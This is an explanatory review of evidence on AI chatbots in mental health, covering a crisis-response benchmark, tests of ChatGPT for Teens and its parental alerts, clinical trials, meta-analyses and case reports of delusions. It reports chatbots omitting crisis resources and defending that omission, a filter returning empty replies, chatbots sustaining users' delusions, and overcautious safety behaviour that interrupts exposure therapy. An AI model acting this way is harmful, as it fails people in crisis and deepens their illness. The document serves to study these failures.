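The median model scored 71.4%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9%. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, came last with 41.2%, mostly because its replies often showed no sign of recognizing the crisis. Model answers that the clinicians had edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the list while editing, so this shows only that a reply can satisfy nearly every item.

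| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Engage with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models have largely learned what to avoid, but they are weaker at doing what a crisis counselor would do. A test that counted only refusals or dangerous answers would not detect this weakness. The disclaimer score matters less than it appears to, because the drafting template put a disclaimer on every list whether or not the clinician would have thought of one, and disclaimers carry only about 5% of the total weight.

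Nix (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. On DistressBench, in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, its final reply missed at least one step that clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases, they found that the chatbot had suggested some kind of human help during the conversation in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%.

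Together, these figures mean that a model recognized the crisis and then suggested no human help in about 2% of cases (0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019). That is a much smaller problem than 35.3% would be, although 2% would still be a large number of people on a service with a billion users. Most of the difference comes from advice that was too general, or that was given earlier but missing from the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations among the 200, the chatbot had suggested human help earlier and did not repeat it.

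Based on the published counts, models met every recognition item in only about 68% of the conversations that had both kinds of item. Some of the failures may reflect disputes over wording, since clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the distress or can show understanding through its content. They agreed less on recognition than on any other category.

Models scored about the same on average when the user was planning self-harm (70.0%) as when the user was acting on it (71.9%), although a human counselor would respond to those two people very differently. Scores for users under 18 and for adults were also almost identical, but the lists for both groups required much the same resources, so the test doesn't measure whether the replies suited a child.

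The ranking partly reflects reply length. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, more than twice the typical 320, and a longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item. After a statistical adjustment for length, the model fell from first to seventh. The adjustment may overcorrect, since a safety plan takes space, but a person in acute distress may not read 747 words. Rein and colleagues also have only weak evidence that clinicians would prefer the higher-scoring replies.

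To test whether the failures came from a lack of knowledge, the researchers showed 22 models their own replies that had failed an item, each paired with a reply that satisfied it. The models nearly always picked the satisfactory reply when told the item, but when asked only which reply was better, they usually chose their own and often wrote that leaving out a resource was right. More training on what crisis lines exist would therefore probably achieve little. The models seem to apply a different standard from the clinicians for when to mention one, and a developer would have to decide which standard to train for. The models may also just favor their own style, because they chose the alternative more often when another AI model had written it.

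In the most striking guardrail failure, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with an escalating, agitated user, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide, so a filter was apparently reacting to hostile language rather than to danger. Rein and colleagues reached the model through an intermediary service and could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to that service. Users of Anthropic's own app may never have encountered it. The rate fell to 1.7% with Claude Fable 5.1, which gave the newer model a higher overall score, but its replies scored slightly lower than Fable 5's on the conversations both had answered.

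### ChatGPT for Teens and alerts to parents

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's guardrails on teenagers' accounts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It sent the same messages in July and early August and again between 25 August and 28 September. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health messages called for a crisis resource.

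| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could be chance. The share of replies that named a crisis line fell more, but the change varied widely by topic. It fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Before the launch, almost all of ChatGPT's replies to these 201 messages contained a question, often about whether the user was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterward.

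The institute's clinicians thought much of what ChatGPT wrote was sound, and in some areas better than before. For instance, it refused to help with extreme dieting and correctly identified physical danger signs. The institute acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effects of the teen mode from those of any change to the underlying model over the same weeks. The testers also reported that, deep into a simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT asked the user to choose which of two replies they preferred, an odd request because someone in that state is poorly placed to judge.

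To test parental alerts, the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and played teenagers who talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Some conversations lasted under five minutes and others an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the institute's longer testing, which used other linked accounts for weeks at a time, ChatGPT sent four alerts. Two came within an hour of the first serious disclosure, one came after three hours and one after three days. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

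OpenAI disputes this. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's response that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay can explain only some of the missing alerts. The institute's own explanation rests on only four alerts, and an account with hundreds of messages about crises differs from a new one in many ways. Still, because crises are rare, a company would have reason to build a system that waits for repeated evidence. Such a system spares many families a false alarm but misses a teenager's first disclosure.

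OpenAI also said that its larger-scale data showed more crisis lines appearing for users under 18 during the study period. Both sides could be right, because the institute measured how often crisis lines appeared in reply to messages that called for them, whereas a company's count also rises when more teenagers raise the subject or when crisis lines appear where nobody needs them. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often crisis lines appeared in conversations that clinicians had judged to need one.

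The institute discloses in its summary, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, that it takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and that it keeps editorial control. It did not measure how closely its reviewers agreed, which weakens its judgments about tone and quality more than its counts of crisis lines and alerts.

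## Clinical trials of mental health chatbots

A chatbot could do well on every test of its replies without making its users less depressed. Finding out whether users get better requires a randomized controlled trial that measures symptoms. GAO lists "unproven effectiveness" among the challenges, and researchers can now check that against dozens of trials.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College lab has been developing for mental health treatment since 2019. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Therabot is generative, meaning it composes its own replies. The team trained it on fictional conversations between therapists and patients that experts had written to follow cognitive behavioral therapy.

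The researchers recruited 210 adults across the United States through ads on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety disorder (persistent, excessive worry), or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed, but according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they reported their symptoms themselves. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment.

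Researchers randomly assigned 106 people to get Therabot immediately and 104 to a waiting list to get it eight weeks later. For the first four weeks, the app prompted its users daily to start a conversation. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points on the waiting list. The difference, 3.5 points, is the best estimate of Therabot's effect. The other 2.63 points, or 43% of the Therabot group's improvement, would probably have come with time alone. The Therabot group also improved significantly more on anxiety and eating disorder symptoms, and it was still ahead on all three after eight weeks.

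News reports usually quote larger numbers: a 51% fall in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are the changes within the Therabot group, without subtracting the improvement in the waiting-list group.

About 95% of the Therabot group tried the chatbot. They sent an average of 260 messages over 24 days, which took about six hours. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, equates this to eight therapy sessions. Participants rated their working bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

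Staff reviewed the conversations throughout. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. According to Crisis Now, it was also designed to keep talking and attempt crisis intervention. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant's suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. If Therabot wrote one reply per message, staff corrected about one in 2,000 replies.

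This is a low rate, but it comes from a supervised chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened in those 28 cases if nobody had been reading. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Further Therabot trials are finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Jacobson and Heinz now have a financial interest in the results because they have founded a company to release Therabot.

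### What each comparison group can show

Jacobson also described the results as comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The Therabot trial is not strong evidence for this claim because it had no therapy group. The claim depends on comparing the trial's participants with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill to begin with.

| Comparison group | What it means if the chatbot does better | What remains unknown |
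|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | The chatbot helps more than time alone | Whether any program that offered attention and hope would do as well |
| Information leaflet or e-book | The chatbot helps more than written advice | Whether the therapy technique matters, or just having something to talk to |
| Another app or chatbot | Whatever differs between the two programs helps | Whether either is better than nothing |
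| Human therapist | The chatbot can substitute for that kind of therapy, for those patients | Whether it could replace other therapies or treat sicker patients |

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look good. Researchers can't hide from participants which group they are in. People given a new app expect to feel better, which can affect both their mood and their questionnaire answers. People on the waiting list may be disappointed, or may put off seeking other help because they know their turn is coming.

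Trials can hide which treatment each person received when both groups get a chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial that gave 81 people a version of the chatbot Woebot with generative features and 79 people its rule-based version, which selects from replies written in advance. Neither participants nor researchers knew who had which version. This kind of comparison is the cleanest way to find out what generative AI adds, but each participant took part for only two weeks in the autumn of 2023, with no follow-up, and the trial focused on safety and user experience.

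To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers convert the results to a common scale:

effect size = (improvement with the chatbot − improvement in the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.2, the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 58% of the comparison group. (Many papers reverse the sign. Here, a positive number always favors the chatbot.)

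*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials in university students published in October 2026, estimated different effects on depression depending on what the chatbots were compared with. The effect was 0.41 in three comparisons with no treatment or a low-intensity alternative, and −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.91 to 0.58) in two comparisons with another conversational program. That interval is too wide to show that the benefit disappears, but there is no sign in these trials that the chatbots were better than the other programs.

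### Trials of rule-based chatbots

The early evidence comes from rule-based chatbots. In the first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot, some college students used Woebot for two weeks while others received only information. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, the effect size for depression was about 0.44, but the groups did not differ significantly on anxiety. The 14 studies in that review consistently found short-term reductions in depression, and their results on anxiety were mixed.

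These results may not apply to ChatGPT or Therabot. A generative chatbot can respond to problems that no script covers, which might make it more effective, but it can also depart from the exercise that made the scripted program work. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the two kinds separately. It found that rule-based chatbots had a modest effect on depression, but found no robust evidence that chatbots built on language models work. The second finding could mean that those chatbots are less effective, or just that fewer good trials had tested them.

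### Trials of generative chatbots since Therabot

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few trials that included a general-purpose chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative chatbot that delivered solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users had somewhat better results on depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

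The trial was a pilot, and it was too small to settle the matter. With n people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

2.8 × √(2 / n)

Three equal groups of 62 could therefore reliably detect an effect of 0.5, but only a larger one if people dropped out. To detect an effect of 0.2, a trial needs about 390 people per group. The finding of "no significant difference" in this trial is thus compatible with a useful benefit, with no benefit, and with ChatGPT being as good as the specialized program.

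In a longer study, however, giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a full year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). Access is a weaker treatment than use, because some people who are offered an app never open it. Also, only about one in eight women have depressive symptoms around the time of birth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*), so a chatbot that helped every one of them would barely change the average among all mothers. But a health system would probably offer an app to everyone, and the result counts against using chatbots that way.

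Some trials measure other outcomes. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generative AI increases people's engagement with therapy. The research team includes staff of the AI company Limbic. This use of AI is closer to the supporting role GAO describes as an opportunity, though people can engage more with a program without getting better.

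### A trial against group therapy

The largest comparison with human treatment took place in Israel between April and October 2025. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 university students with self-reported psychological distress to 12 weeks of a chatbot platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. The published summary describes Kai as "conversational AI", which could mean a generative or a partly scripted chatbot.

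On a 21-point anxiety scale, students given Kai improved by 2.17 points more than those in group therapy and 2.15 points more than those on the waiting list. Their depression scores improved by 1.99 points more than those of students on the waiting list, and they reported greater gains in well-being than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

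The anxiety results show only that the chatbot Kai was better than no treatment. Kai outperformed group therapy led by human therapists, but group therapy itself did no better than the waiting list, since Kai's leads over the two groups differed by only 0.02 points (2.17 − 2.15). The well-being results are stronger evidence for Kai, because group therapy outperformed the waiting list by about 3.4 points and Kai outperformed group therapy by another 5.7.

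Kai also had a human team on call around the clock, and the system alerted the team to signs of acute distress, according to a news release on EurekAlert!. In the same release, the researchers stress that AI is no substitute for human treatment, particularly in complex conditions such as PTSD. In Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, they suggest that it is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

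A chatbot might relieve general distress but not PTSD, possibly because some effective treatments are uncomfortable. In prolonged exposure, a therapist has the patient deliberately revisit a traumatic memory until it becomes less frightening. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models acknowledged the patient's feelings almost perfectly, but at the highest severity level, three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They tended to calm the patient mid-exercise or suggest a crisis line when a therapist would have continued. Other AI models did the scoring and no patients took part, so this explanation still needs to be tested in a trial.

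### What the trials show together

The newest meta-analysis, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covers only generative AI. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes it. The meta-analysis included 20 randomized trials from 19,475 records. The pooled effect was 0.21 on depression and 0.14 on anxiety. The depression effect is about one point on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5 points.

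The confidence interval for depression ran from 0.02 to 0.41, just excluding zero. Results varied between trials more than chance would explain, and a method that accounts more fully for this variation widened the interval to between −0.04 and 0.46 without changing the estimate. Generative chatbots probably still reduce depression slightly, but the evidence is too weak to rule out no effect.

Other meta-analyses found larger effects, mostly by pooling different trials:

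- SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog essay, describes a March 2026 analysis by Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues of 39 trials of chatbots.
- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November 2026, is limited to chatbots that use that therapy.
- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, from June 2026, covers 11 trials with 2,220 people.
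- Suhas BN and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 18 trials with 3,477 people.

| Trials pooled | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots, 20 trials | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Sohn and colleagues, 39 trials | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Depression trials, June 2026 | 0.46 (interval includes zero) | not covered |
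| Zhong and colleagues, 18 trials | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The five analyses all found effects on depression in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they overlap, so they don't independently confirm one another, and pooling trials cannot remove a flaw that most of them share. In the analysis of generative chatbots, 14 of 20 trials had a high risk of bias and 2 had a low risk. In the analysis by Sohn and colleagues, 35 of 39 had a high risk, mainly because participants knew which treatment they were getting. That analysis also found signs of publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

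An average can also hide wide differences between chatbots. The June 2026 analysis estimated that the true effect of a future, similar program would probably lie between −0.58 and 1.50. The next chatbot might help a great deal or do nothing, or its users might do worse than the comparison group. A buyer therefore can't assume from the average benefit that a particular app works.

It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Zhong and colleagues found the largest effects at about eight weeks and no substantial effects on depression or anxiety three months later. Few of the trials of generative chatbots followed people for longer than three months.

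GAO's word "unproven" therefore fits generative chatbots well, particularly general-purpose ones, which few trials have included. It is too sweeping for rule-based chatbots, which have repeatedly reduced depression in the short term, though usually by a modest amount. The evidence for Therabot falls between these. It has one good result against a waiting list, but nobody has yet repeated that result against a stronger comparison group.

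### Why trials say little about rare harm

Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them has a serious event, such as a suicide attempt. If the true rate of such events is p, the probability of seeing none is

(1 − p)^100

At p = 3%, this is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A trial of 100 people with no events is therefore still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. This is the rule of three (3/n), which also gave the upper limit for RAND's survey. A rate of 3% would be 30,000 people per million users.

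To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to treat 30,000 people without a single event. That is about four times the 7,401 participants in Sohn and colleagues' depression analysis, many of whom were in comparison groups and never used the chatbot.

Events that do occur are also hard to interpret, because people with depression sometimes attempt suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. If 4 of 100 chatbot users and 2 of 100 people on the waiting list had a crisis, the rate would be twice as high among chatbot users, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

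Trials also tend to be safer than ordinary use. Researchers often exclude people at high risk of suicide, and teams such as those behind Therabot and Kai can intervene. In some trials, researchers barely check for harm. The trials of generative chatbots in the newest meta-analysis reported little about safety, so the lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that none occurred.

### The claim that only 16% have been tested

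Suhas BN and colleagues open their paper by stating that only 16% of chatbot "interventions" that use a large language model have had rigorous testing of clinical efficacy, a statistic that critics of chatbots often repeat. They cite a 2025 systematic review in World Psychiatry by Hua, Siddals, Ma and others.

That review covered 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them into three tiers. Bench testing checks whether the technology works, pilot testing checks whether people will use it, and clinical efficacy testing checks whether symptoms improve. Of the studies of chatbots built on language models, 16% tested clinical efficacy and 77% were still in early validation. Across all kinds of chatbot, 47% of studies tested efficacy, and Suhas BN and colleagues report 50% for rule-based chatbots.

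The share of studies that test efficacy can differ greatly from the share of chatbots tested for it. If the only chatbot in a sample went through five technical tests and then one clinical trial, 17% of the studies would have tested efficacy, even though every chatbot in the sample had been tested for it. The share of studies can also overstate the share of chatbots. SmarterArticles argues that the share among products people use is almost certainly lower than 16%, because a review of academic papers leaves out apps that nobody has studied. That is plausible, but no one has counted those apps.

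The word "rigorous" is also an addition. Hua and colleagues define the top tier by its purpose, measuring whether symptoms fall, and a study can measure that badly. The count also stops in 2024, before the Therabot results. Language-model chatbots were still new that year, when they accounted for 45% of new chatbot studies, and technical tests normally come before trials. The 16% is good evidence that research on efficacy lagged behind the technology in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how many of today's chatbots have been tested in a trial.

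*A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found that 16% of the studies it covered had safeguards against potentially harmful content, and only 18% had a protocol for detecting risk, such as signs of self-harm.

### Replacing a therapist or replacing nothing

The American Psychological Association advises people not to use chatbots in place of a professional. The National Academy of Medicine brought together experts from Columbia University, a hospital, the American Psychological Association and The Jed Foundation. Their topics included how clinicians and technology companies could collaborate, which implies that clinicians would stay involved. The people who run the trials largely agree. "There is no replacement for in-person care," Jacobson told Dartmouth, adding that "there are nowhere near enough providers to go around".

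The opposing argument starts from the second half of that remark. Someone who can't get a therapist isn't giving one up by using a chatbot, and needs to know only whether the chatbot is better than the alternative they have. Bory makes a version of this case for people waiting for treatment. SmarterArticles extends it to the rest of the world, citing World Health Organization figures that show a median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and low-income countries where fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety receive any care.

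On this view, a waiting list is the right comparison for many users, whatever its weaknesses as a scientific control, and several chatbots have already done better than one. But the argument applies only where care is scarce. SmarterArticles points out that the median patient of England's national talking therapy service starts treatment 21 days after referral. The argument would also fail for people who could get care but stop looking because a chatbot seems good enough, and the surveys don't show how common that is. The alternative to a new generative chatbot may also be a cheap rule-based program or a self-help book, which some people would find just as useful.

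The severity of the illness matters too. In *Warning*, the psychiatrist Frances (2025) considers chatbots useful for most users, who have everyday problems or milder disorders, but dangerous for people with severe ones. Frances is a critic of chatbots, yet found that the recent chatbot therapy sessions reviewed for *Warning* were "all" good and "some brilliant". But Frances was judging transcripts, which don't show whether the patients recovered.

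Pilot studies have begun to compare chatbots with people. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used a human service that many members of the public could reach, but a nurse's advice on a hotline is different from a course of therapy.

A trial could decide the dispute by randomly assigning people already waiting for individual therapy to start it now, use a chatbot, or keep waiting. Comparing the chatbot with waiting would test whether it helps people who can't yet get therapy, and comparing it with therapy would test whether it can be a substitute. Comparing therapy with waiting would confirm that the therapy worked, which the Israeli trial did not confirm for anxiety. Clinicians who don't know which group each person is in should assess symptoms, and the chatbot should have no more human supervision than it has in ordinary use.

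Finding no difference between the chatbot and the therapist would not be enough to show that one can substitute for the other, since small trials routinely fail to find differences. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot could be and still count as a substitute. If they set that limit at an effect size of 0.2, they would need about 390 people in each of the three groups, or nearly 1,200 in all, before allowing for dropouts. The Israeli researchers recruited almost that many.

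Follow-up should last at least six months. It should last longer for people who received treatment than for the waiting group, because it would be unethical to keep that group waiting beyond the normal delay. The researchers would also need to record whether chatbot users later turned down therapy when it became available. If the chatbot helped more than waiting but less than therapy, it would be worth offering to people on the waiting list, but the health system should still provide them with a therapist. A company may replace the model before such a trial ends, so the researchers would need its agreement to keep the tested version available.

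## Records of real use: company data, health records and lawsuits

Trials provide little information about rare harm, so most evidence about people who harmed themselves after using a chatbot comes from ordinary use. Because these people were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot, it is hard to tell what would have happened to them without one.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known company figures appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated the shares of weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning, of psychosis or mania, and of emotional reliance on the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

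| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

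Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside mental health experts review them, and used software to find matching conversations. The flagged share needs correcting for the software's errors. If precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity, then

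true share = flagged share × precision / recall

If the software flagged 0.15% of users, but half of those flags were false alarms and it found 80% of the real cases, the true share would be about 0.09%. If 90% of the flags were right but it found only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.27%. OpenAI published neither the share of flags that were right (precision) nor the share of real cases found (recall). It called the estimates initial and warned that small differences in method could change them significantly.

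ChatGPT had grown to over 900 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. At the 2025 share, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. But the share may have changed, and OpenAI cautioned that its later measurements might not be comparable with those from 2025.

None of the estimates measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. The 0.15% would include someone who was already suicidal and found a crisis line through the app, as well as someone the chatbot pushed closer to an attempt. Federal surveys find that about 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide each year, so a service this large would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on anyone. The estimate also misses people in danger who never write about it, and it would rise if more people felt able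 to confide in the chatbot.

Emotional reliance is slightly different, because nobody could become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI tried to count only worrying attachment, such as attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But some of the users it counted may have turned to ChatGPT because their relationships had already broken down.

OpenAI's figures on the chatbot's replies come closer to measuring harm. The company estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced by 65% the share of replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the earlier share, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one reply that mattered each week, 42,000 people a week would still get a poor one in the first case, and 4,200 in the second.

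The update also met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a failure is somewhat uncertain.

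### Conversations that ended in delusions

A few researchers have obtained whole conversations from users. Mills Rodrigo reports that Jared Moore, who led the Stanford test of single messages, became convinced that simulations were not enough. Moore and colleagues then analyzed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, an average of about 21,000 each. They found that users and chatbots both contributed to the delusions. A user's contribution could have a strong immediate effect, while the chatbot kept the delusion going.

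Some of these logs came from the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. In separate interviews with nine people who had experienced a spiral, more than half said they had first used the chatbot for practical tasks and work. Wei calls this gradual change of subject "relational drift".

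If the pattern is typical, surveys that ask about mental health use and safeguards that apply only to mental health apps will both miss many of the people at risk. But people send their conversations to the Human Line Project because something went wrong, so the collection can show how a spiral develops but not how many ChatGPT users experience one.

### Psychiatric records and case reports

Health records can reveal cases that never reach a journalist or a lawyer. Researchers at Aarhus University and its hospital searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. Of about 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of the terms, and these concerned 126 patients.

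Two researchers read the 181 notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes worsened delusions as the main problem. Eleven patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders. Mania, obsessions and depression each affected fewer than five.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the search, but this isn't the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The search terms appeared in the records of only 0.23% of patients, which is surely far below actual use. Of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, 30% had signs of possible harm. That share probably overstates the risk, because staff have more reason to write about a chatbot when it seems to be causing problems.

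Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes the cases are "the tip of the iceberg". He attributes part of the increase in cases over time to greater awareness among staff. According to Aarhus University, the study does not establish that chatbots caused the harm, but Østergaard thinks enough is known to call them risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His warning is reasonable advice for patients, who lose little by being careful, but it is a clinical judgment that can't be confirmed from the records alone.

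Some clinicians have counted cases among the people they see. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* describes a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who saw seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. Some had no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, examined about 30 people facing violent felony charges and concluded that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. Neither count can be generalized to ordinary users, because both clinicians see people who are already in serious trouble.

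Individual case reports give more detail about the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on antipsychotic medication, he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, whereas before he had spent a few hours on games and social media. The chatbot may have made his treatment less effective, but he already had delusions when clinicians diagnosed him.

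In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, drugs partly explained the patient's psychosis. The clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not as the primary cause.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a July 2026 review, covers 35 sources on such outcomes. Collecting more cases can make a pattern clearer, but a review that selects for people who became ill can't show how common the illness is among users. *The Parallel Consultation*, another 2026 review, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis. The case reports behind it can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but can't establish that it does.

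### Whether illness or heavy use came first

People who are becoming ill may use chatbots more because of the illness. Someone developing psychosis often sleeps badly, avoids friends and looks for an explanation of strange experiences. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often ask search engines about their delusions. These people would presumably now ask a chatbot instead.

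This alone could produce a strong association between heavy use and psychosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 people develop psychosis in a year and that chatbots have no effect on any of them. Suppose also that 60% of people who are becoming ill use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else.

| | Develop psychosis | Don't develop psychosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
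| Heavy users | 60 | 19,980 | 0.30% |
| Everyone else | 40 | 79,920 | 0.05% |

Heavy users would have six times the rate of psychosis even though the chatbot harmed nobody.

Studies of less severe problems suggest that much of the association with chatbot use comes from who becomes a heavy user. In one paper from the review, 3,843 adolescents were assessed twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect, while people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

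Neither study was about psychosis, and neither rules out harm to a small number of vulnerable people, which an average can hide. Illness and chatbot use can also reinforce each other. A person may turn to a chatbot because of a newly forming delusion, and the chatbot may then make the delusion harder to give up. Moore's analysis of chat logs points to such a loop, but it could not compare those users with similar people who never used a chatbot.

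### What 119 papers on harm contain

Diel and colleagues published their review in npj Digital Medicine in August 2026. They screened 3,137 articles on mental health harms from chatbots built on language models and included 119.

| Topic | Papers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary, with no new data |
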